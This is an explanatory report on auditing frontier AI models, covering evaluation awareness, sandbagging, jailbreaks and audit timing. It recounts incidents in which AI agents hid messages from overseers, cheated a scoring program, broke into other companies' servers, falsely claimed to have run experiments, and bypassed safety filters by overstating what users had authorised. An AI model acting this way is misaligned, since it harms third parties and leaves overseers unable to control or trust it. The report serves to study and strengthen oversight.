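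Models sometimes fail tests for reasons unrelated to their ability. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found cases where the model had refused the task or the tools had not worked properly.

### Improvements after release

A thorough test can still miss what a model will be able to do a few months later. Customers connect models to new tools and programmers write better scaffolding, which can make a model more capable without changing its weights. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that better access to tools through scaffolding consistently raised models' scores on AISI's cyber evaluations. Further training can also add capabilities.

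Auditors can allow for this by setting the cutoff well below the dangerous level. Suppose they worry about a model that can complete a 40-hour attack, and they expect new tools to double the length of attack a model can complete within six months. They could then set the cutoff at 20 hours for an audit meant to stay valid for six months. But the estimate of future gains could easily be wrong, and a wide margin would flag many harmless models. Auditors could choose a smaller margin for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

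### Test scores and real harm

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to harm. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a result that stands in for the one that matters. Lower blood pressure, for example, is useful evidence about a heart drug only if it predicts fewer heart attacks among the patients who will take the drug. Similarly, a virology test is useful evidence about weapons only if people helped by high-scoring models get further towards making a weapon. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, can check this only on safer tasks than making weapons.

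Scores can overstate danger as well as understate it. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* describes simplified tests of whether AI could copy itself to other computers, which involve steps such as obtaining computing power or passing identity checks. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025. Although models could do many of the steps, AISI still thought that real replication without human help was unlikely.

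Other benchmarks measure something different from what people use them to show. Kaur examined eight that people cite when arguing that a model is fit for release. One of them, XSTest, uses 250 safe requests to see whether a model refuses too often. A good score is welcome but gives almost no evidence of whether the model produces harmful answers. Models can also learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm itself. Attackers have got round refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or writing it in code. A better test would include wordings and kinds of attack that the developer has not seen.

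### Harms spread across many users

Some harms, such as addiction to AI, would not show up in any single conversation, so a tester who reads conversations one at a time may see nothing wrong. If an assistant caused serious dependence in 1 of every 10,000 users, it would affect 10,000 people among 100 million users. A trial with 1,000 volunteers would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such person, and the dependence might take months to develop.

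The trial would also need a comparison group, because some people become lonely or dependent on technology anyway. The methoxyflurane researchers expected some patients to have liver problems whatever painkiller they received, so they also followed a similar number of patients who did not take the drug. A developer could similarly compare groups of users after release. Before release, an auditor can look for warning signs, such as the model flattering users or discouraging them from ending a conversation, and can check whether the company is ready to measure the harm later.

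### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

Developers can defend a release in two main ways. They can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm (an inability argument), or that refusals, filters and monitoring will stop people from using a capability it may have (a safeguard argument). In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. In May 2025, it published an example of a case that relies on safeguards against misuse.

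As models improve, developers have to move from arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm to arguing that its safeguards are adequate. Nobody can plausibly argue that GPT-6 Astra is unable to attack a network, since it solved AISI's hardest cyber range every time. Releasing it could still be reasonable if the safeguards are strong enough. Some models need both arguments because they are dangerous in one field and weak in another.

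A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is easier to audit than a claim that its safeguards work, because inability covers more situations. If a model cannot help make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether a user finds a jailbreak or a thief steals the weights. To test for inability, an auditor can switch off the safeguards and try to get the best performance from the model. A safeguard argument has to cover every route to the capability, because attackers can choose the least protected one. It also fails completely if someone steals the weights and removes the refusals, so the auditor has to examine the company's security as well.

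Attackers can develop new methods after an audit ends. According to BABL AI, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it had tested by the end of 2025, although some newer models took far more time and expertise to defeat. An audit completed in January 2026 could not have tested against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique AISI described the following month that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

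External testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a steady rate, the 3/n rule gives a rough upper limit of one every 333 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people trying for an hour each could find as many as 30, and only one of them would need to publish the method. Most people are less skilled than professional testers, so this probably overestimates what amateurs would find, but a well-funded group could put in far more than 1,000 hours.

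Using several layers of safeguards helps, but it is hard to measure how much. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the model wrongly answers 2%, only 1 in 5,000 gets through when the failures are independent. But if every disguise that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 1 in 100 gets through. An auditor who tests the layers separately and multiplies the failure rates could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 50, so auditors also need to attack the layers together.

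Safeguards also depend on people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Relevant questions include whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. If a filter sends 500 alerts a day to a team that can read 100, testing the filter will not reveal the problem. The auditor would have to look at the team's workload, which could change the following week.

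### What imperfect audits can still do

Supporters of audits can accept these limits and still argue that an audit can be useful without proving a model safe. SecureBio's tests led OpenAI to strengthen GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release, though they did not establish that the model was harmless. Similarly, when medical researchers learned how little a small drug trial can rule out, they made trials larger and more rigorous rather than abandoning them.

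Finding a fault helps only if somebody fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 211 adverse findings that could point to a safety hazard. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without disclosing it, so the true response rate is probably higher. Still, the study gives good reason to require companies to respond to an auditor's findings and to have the auditor check the fixes.

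Audits can also deter false claims without catching most of them. Suppose a developer makes 100 statements about its safety practices, five of which are false, and an auditor checks ten at random. The auditor has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false statement. If the developer does not know which ten the auditor will choose, it has a strong reason to correct all five, as long as being caught would mean losing customers or facing a penalty. Deterrence works best for claims that can be checked against records, and much less well when a developer sincerely but mistakenly believes that a model lacks a capability.

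A clean report could persuade people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The auditor can reduce this danger by stating the number of independent trials, the budget for each and the detection rate on a model known to have the capability. Readers could then work out roughly what the result rules out. Current practice falls well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

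## Models that behave differently when tested

A clean audit result is informative only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Most audited products do; a kettle, for example, draws the same current in a laboratory as in a kitchen. But a language model's answer depends on its entire input, including any signs that the scenario is artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

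The closest precedent comes from the car industry. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had designed the deception, so investigators could look for the code, question the people responsible and prosecute them. A language model can develop different behaviour under test during training, without anyone intending it. The developer may then be as mistaken as the auditor about how the model behaves, and interviews with honest staff will not reveal the difference.

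### Recognition, changed behaviour and underperformance

People often run together three claims about a model, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | It distinguishes tests from real use better than chance | It often answers "test", which it might also do for real use |
| It behaves better because it recognises them | Its behaviour changes when researchers raise or lower its awareness and keep the task the same | It mentions testing and also behaves well |
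| It deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging) | It can do the task in other conditions, and its score falls when a high score would have unwelcome results | It gets a low score, which a refusal or a broken tool could explain |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Nayan et al., 2026) reports that how well a model spots tests does not determine whether it acts on what it has noticed, or whether it can control this.

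Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it has mistaken a real system for a simulation, it will do real damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a measure of this error, which the model made significantly less often than Mythos 5 did.

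Even a model that fails to recognise some tests could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, an auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it also mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, the rate in ordinary use will be 0.9%, nine times as high. An auditor who ran 1,000 independent tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

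### How often models recognise tests

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. The wording of the question affected the answers, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older models.

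These scores are well above chance. But a model may not distinguish tests from real use unless asked, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. The method also assumes that models answer the question honestly, which remains untested. The records of real use came from public sources and probably differ from any one company's traffic.

Models also bring up testing without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers do not share). They also report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo describes how researchers tried to prevent such a rise in a small training run by removing every example that showed awareness from its early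 part. Awareness still increased, and Apollo's head concludes that developers should expect this whenever they train modern models by reinforcement learning.

Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often they are aware of it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned testing less than 1% of the time, but their behavior did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of it. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that awareness might be more common than it believed.

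Some outside evaluators have already found that a model's awareness of being tested limits what they can conclude. This awareness was METR's main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. Declining was reasonable, because a favourable report might have reassured people without good evidence.

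### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best experiments change a model's awareness that it is being tested without changing the task. Researchers find a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then strengthen or weaken it as the model runs, a technique called steering. Hua and colleagues (2025) steered a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

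That experiment shows that steering can expose a difference in behaviour that someone has built into a model, but not that ordinary models have one. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, published by Microsoft, applied the method to several openly available reasoning models. Changing how aware the models were of being tested significantly affected how safely they behaved, and the effect differed from model to model. Li and colleagues add that Anthropic has shifted safety-relevant behaviour in its own models in the same way.

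Other findings seem to point the opposite way. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis of 32,000 runs on six models, found that test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in refusals better than the models' own remarks about testing did, though this is only a correlation. The results are compatible with the steering experiments if much of the relevant awareness never appears in the models' output. An auditor therefore cannot correct for awareness by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test.

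Anthropic has also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. For Mythos 5.1, it had an AI investigator use a tool that translates the model's activations into text, then compare the translations with what the model wrote. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user had become heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". In other cases, the translations showed the model treating a request as a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. Most of the conversations came from an early version of the model and had already been flagged by Anthropic's monitoring, so these examples cannot show how common either pattern is.

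According to cheema, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of test conversations, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Steering the model in the same conversations would provide stronger evidence than a judge model's ratings, because it would show whether the choice changed and in which direction.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score can help to justify a release. It makes these tests less likely to detect a dangerous capability, so a pass is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. To look for sandbagging, testers can give a model a reason to do badly, such as a note saying that a high score will lead the developers to remove some of its knowledge. They then compare its scores on the same questions with and without the note. Testers can also train the model briefly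 on similar tasks. If its score rises much more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the ability already.

There is some evidence of sandbagging in a frontier model. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark underperformed and took covert actions to preserve its deployment. The model also mentioned testing more often than any other Apollo had examined, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt a model into misbehaving.

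Anthropic used a grader model to check 500 randomly chosen records from Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological tests, and 300 from its cyber tests, for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). None scored above 1 out of 10. The only record with a high score for strange behaviour contained garbled output that did not look deliberate. These results make frequent, visible sandbagging unlikely, but even if the grader never missed a case, 800 clean records could rule out only rates above about 0.4%. Anthropic describes the check as lightweight, and the grader had no access to the model's internals, so it might have missed underperformance that left no trace in the text.

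### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game to test whether investigators could uncover a planted problem. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models that developers use to rate answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three of them found out. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and using tools to interpret its internal activity.

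Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed was the one with only API access. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the game does not show which mattered more. One failure is also weak evidence that API access can never be enough. The teams knew there was something to find, but in a real audit there may be nothing, and investigators have to decide when to stop.

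The game remains one of the better arguments for deeper access, because it tested whole investigations. A regulator could also test auditors the same way, by including a model with a planted problem among those they examine.

### More realistic tests

If a model cannot distinguish a test from real use, it cannot behave differently in the two. Ivanov, who developed a set of alignment tests called LURE, argues that a model can suspect it is being tested, as long as it suspects this equally often in real use. Ivanov reports making tests that were indistinguishable from real data. Many standard tests are much easier to recognise. When Li and colleagues averaged three frontier models' judgements, a number of benchmarks scored above 0.83 on a scale where 1 means "certainly a test".

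Testers can also start from a real conversation and have the new model write the latest replies, which preserves the user's request and style. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the model that had produced the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how much the conversation seemed like a test. They recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the new one, which is easier for a developer than for an outsider.

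*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, suggests limiting what models learn about evaluation during training. This could be hard now that so much has been written about evaluation online. Muse Spark mentioned the evaluators Apollo and METR by name in its reasoning. Filtering writing about evaluation out of the training data might also make a model less useful to safety researchers.

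Realistic tests can also be dangerous. To test convincingly whether an agent would attack a company, auditors need a target that looks like a company, and the most convincing target is connected to the internet. Agents under test have already acted against real organisations. Auditors therefore have to keep some of the barriers that make a test look artificial, at least when testing for the most harmful behaviour.

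### Evidence from real use

Volkswagen's deception was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University attached measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Records of real use serve a similar purpose for AI. Anthropic monitored staff use of Mythos 5.1 before its release and found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so a small set of artificial tests could easily have missed them.

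An AI system's behaviour in real use is harder to assess than a car's exhaust, because the road researchers measured the same gases as the laboratory did, while an AI monitor has to judge whether an unfamiliar action was improper. Staff at an AI company also ask for different things than the public does, so finding no problems in internal use is weak evidence of how the model treats, for example, lonely users. An outside auditor would need access to private conversations, or a way for the company to run the auditor's checks on them. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

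### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. An auditor could use their methods to look for awareness or intentions that never appear in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent tool with two parts. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The parts are trained together, so a description scores well only if it carries information about the activations.

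The tool revealed unspoken evaluation awareness during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In a later exercise similar to the auditing game, AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the training data. That could help outside auditors, since developers may be more willing to allow supervised use of such a tool than to hand over their data. The tool also exposed a falsehood from an early version of Mythos 5.1, which told a user that a strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs". The translations indicated that the model had never run anything.

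A plausible translation may still be wrong, because the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations and does not directly reward accuracy or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Steering is also hard to interpret, because weakening the pattern associated with tests may alter something else. Researchers can partly control for this by making random changes of the same size and comparing the results. The lie detectors described earlier also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

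A negative result is particularly hard to interpret. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic about using these methods to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little." An auditor can treat a suspicious translation as a lead and check it against the records, but has no comparable way to follow up one that looks innocent.

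In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but it does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors with less text to check.

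## Whether release is the right moment to audit

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos 5.1 when monitoring caught it working around safety filters. The public did not yet have access, so an audit timed for release could have come too late to prevent this. The term "pre-deployment" suggests that danger begins at release, as it does for many products, such as toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing it or using it in-house can endanger the public.

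### Danger before release

METR gives three reasons why a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal its weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. And AI agents working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to other computers. A test shortly before release does little about theft and comes too late for the other two risks if staff have been using the model for months. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strict security measures long before anyone has a product, and METR wants the same for developers of the most powerful AI.

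The essay adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A developer can end public misuse of a hosted model by taking it offline, and can end internal misuse by telling staff to stop. But the weights remain a target for thieves even if nobody uses them.

There is some evidence that access controls fail early. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited testing release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and nothing suggests that it obtained the weights. As for agents acting on their own, Wiblin's episode *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR had a tester spend three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch a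 rogue AI deployment within the company. Two months after Wiblin recorded the episode, agents at OpenAI did something similar without anyone asking them to.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Some training tasks were impossible by mistake, such as one that required an agent without internet access to complete a spreadsheet from online files. Agents could use Artifactory, a program OpenAI hosted so that they could install software without going online. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, and by 26 May agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

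OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board during ExploitGym, a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity made Artifactory crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new board by hiding messages in folder names.

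In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already worked out the hidden strings by cheating. They looked for a way to fool the scoring program because they expected it to check their method too, which OpenAI's version did not do.

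The search led the agents to Hugging Face, which they thought might store relevant material. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' publicly exposed login credentials. Over the next three days, agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Other agents refused, and a few tried to stop it.

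From 13 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Taylor points out that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days earlier.

OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although it had improved the monitors with hindsight.

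The breach is strong evidence for METR's argument. OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" in its first statement, on 21 July, but explained a week later that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. A rule requiring an audit before release would therefore never have applied to it.

### The outside investigation

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards,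 the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and planned fixes, the earlier events in training, and the later break-in at OpenAI.

The first visit was to last two days. After the researchers reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, selected mainly by whether the agent had used the message board. To check for gaps, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

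Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had lied. The researchers also could not question the main model or test how it would behave in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible security measure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any important removals are noted in it.

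According to Goyal and colleagues, no law required OpenAI to report the breach to California. The state's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents injured nobody and were taking an evaluation at the time. Exempting evaluations makes sense when a test is meant to provoke bad behaviour, since otherwise every successful test would need a report, but much less sense once the behaviour reaches another company's servers. *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

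### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. All three incidents began in tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluator. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

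In the first incident, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It recognised that the system was real but continued. In the second, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

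Meta followed on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had also given a Meta model internet access by mistake, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same test environment problem that Anthropic had described, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular says it had told the relevant developers in late July.

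OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, while the agents in these incidents used access that people had left open. But in each case the harm came from testing, which is supposed to make a release safe.

### When the test is the hazard

Evaluators switch off safeguards to measure hacking ability, so a model under test can be more dangerous than the product customers later receive. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

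Outside evaluators face the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One of these agents, running on Mythos 5, invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

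Simply moving audits earlier would mean more tests of this kind, on models that people understand less well. But some precautions are straightforward: before a dangerous test begins, an auditor can check that the network is closed, that someone is watching the run live, and that this person has the authority to stop it. Such checks would have addressed known failures in most of the incidents. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal standards for testing and containment, along with a duty to disclose failures.

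### Findings that expire

An early audit can be out of date by release, because the model will keep changing. Even an audit completed on the day of release soon starts to go out of date. Suppose changes big enough to invalidate a finding happen at random, once every three months on average. The chance that the finding still holds after t months is then e^(−t/3), which is 72% after one month and 14% after six.

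Audit findings could lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor might report that a model could not complete a certain attack, and that this finding lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, gives it a larger token budget or lets it run programs on other computers. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come much too late. Conditions are more precise, but somebody has to notice when one is met. The developer will usually know first and may prefer not to disclose it, so the auditor needs access to a record of changes.

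Major changes can also trigger a new review. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that SB 53 requires a new transparency report before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, since a developer may alter a model every week and nobody could audit it that often.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, partly addresses this by letting developers skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, for risks on which a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The developer compares the new model, one risk at a time, with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different ways for the harm to happen, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant quick tests, and has no known differences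 in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

This saves effort on minor updates, and comparing each update with the same fully assessed model keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. But quick tests mostly measure ability. OpenAI describes the model behind the Hugging Face breach as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it was responsible for most of the attack. It differed partly in its persistence, which a developer might not discover until it had given the model an impossible task. The rule about *known* differences therefore works only if the developer has looked for differences.

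### Four possible checkpoints

| Checkpoint | What an auditor can know | What a refusal can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, security, forecasts, results from earlier models | The existence of a dangerous model | Wrong forecasts may block harmless models |
| Before internal use | The new model's abilities, and who will have access to it | Misuse by staff and harm by internal agents | Slower research, and many models that never reach the public |
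| Before release | The abilities and safeguards of a nearly finished product | Public misuse and publication of the weights | Delay for customers and defenders |
| Continuously after release | Real use, new attacks, effects on many users | Further harm from a hosted model, but little from published weights | Permanent monitoring and access to private data |

An auditor can prevent more at the earlier checkpoints but knows less. Before training, there is no model to test, and forecasts of hacking ability have repeatedly been too low. METR still wants developers to forecast a model's abilities and not to build one that their precautions cannot handle. At this stage, an auditor could more usefully examine what already exists, such as the company's security and its procedure for stopping a training run.

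Taylor compares the timing of audits to the timing of tests in chip manufacturing. A manufacturer that measures a wafer at every step can find out which step went wrong while it can still act, rather than learning only at the end of the line that the wafer has failed. OpenAI's experience supports this. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had risen as training went on. Regular measurements might have revealed the trend weeks before the breach.

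Pausing is expensive, though. If a developer rents 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a day's pause costs nearly $1 million. A pause is easier to justify after an incident than because of a forecast. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the breach, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

METR recommends, at a minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Auditing every research model in full would be excessive, since many never reach the public. The company could give them all a quick screening test and reserve full audits for those that do unusually well or that will have access to important systems. One audit of the company's monitoring and security would also cover many models.

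### Why release still matters

METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, though not sufficient. Release is usually a public event with a date, so outsiders can tell whether a company skipped the audit. Internal use may begin with one researcher trying an unfinished model, and nobody outside the company would know. Just before release, the auditor can also test a nearly final product, including the filters and refusals that customers will encounter. Engineers may not have built these safeguards in time for an earlier audit.

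The main reason to audit just before release is that blocking the model still works then. No customer depends on it yet, and the number of people who could misuse it is about to rise from a company's staff to perhaps hundreds of millions. For an open-weight model, this is the last chance to prevent its spread. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after the Hugging Face breach, which shows that a willing developer can hold back a model late in the process.

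The moment of release is less clear when a company releases a model in stages. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would miss limited releases, such as the release of Mythos in April. A law could instead require the audit before anyone outside the company except testers gets access. Models that a developer never intends to release would need another trigger, such as their first use as agents with access to the company's own systems.

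## Who audits, and who controls the findings

OpenAI had a good deal of control over what the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach could find and publish, however honest those researchers were. An auditor's independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who grants access, who edits the report and who can end the relationship.

A company that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If the company also pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. An auditor who earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years could lose $5 million by publishing findings the developer dislikes. A company that controls access can steer the auditor away from its weak spots, and a company that edits the report can remove any problems the auditor still finds.

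| | Evaluator hired by the company | Government institute | Auditor appointed by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The developer | The government | The regulator |
| Who pays? | The developer or donors | Taxpayers | Often the developer, through a fee or levy |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer, if testing is voluntary | The law |
| Who edits? | The developer can often redact | The government can withhold results | The regulator, within secrecy laws |
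| Who can end it? | The developer | The developer or the government | The regulator |

The third arrangement gives the developer the least control, although a regulator can also be weak or partisan. In 2026, nearly all work by outsiders inside AI companies followed the first arrangement.

### The offers of September 2026

Evaluators had already accepted tight conditions. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Such conditions do not always distort a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

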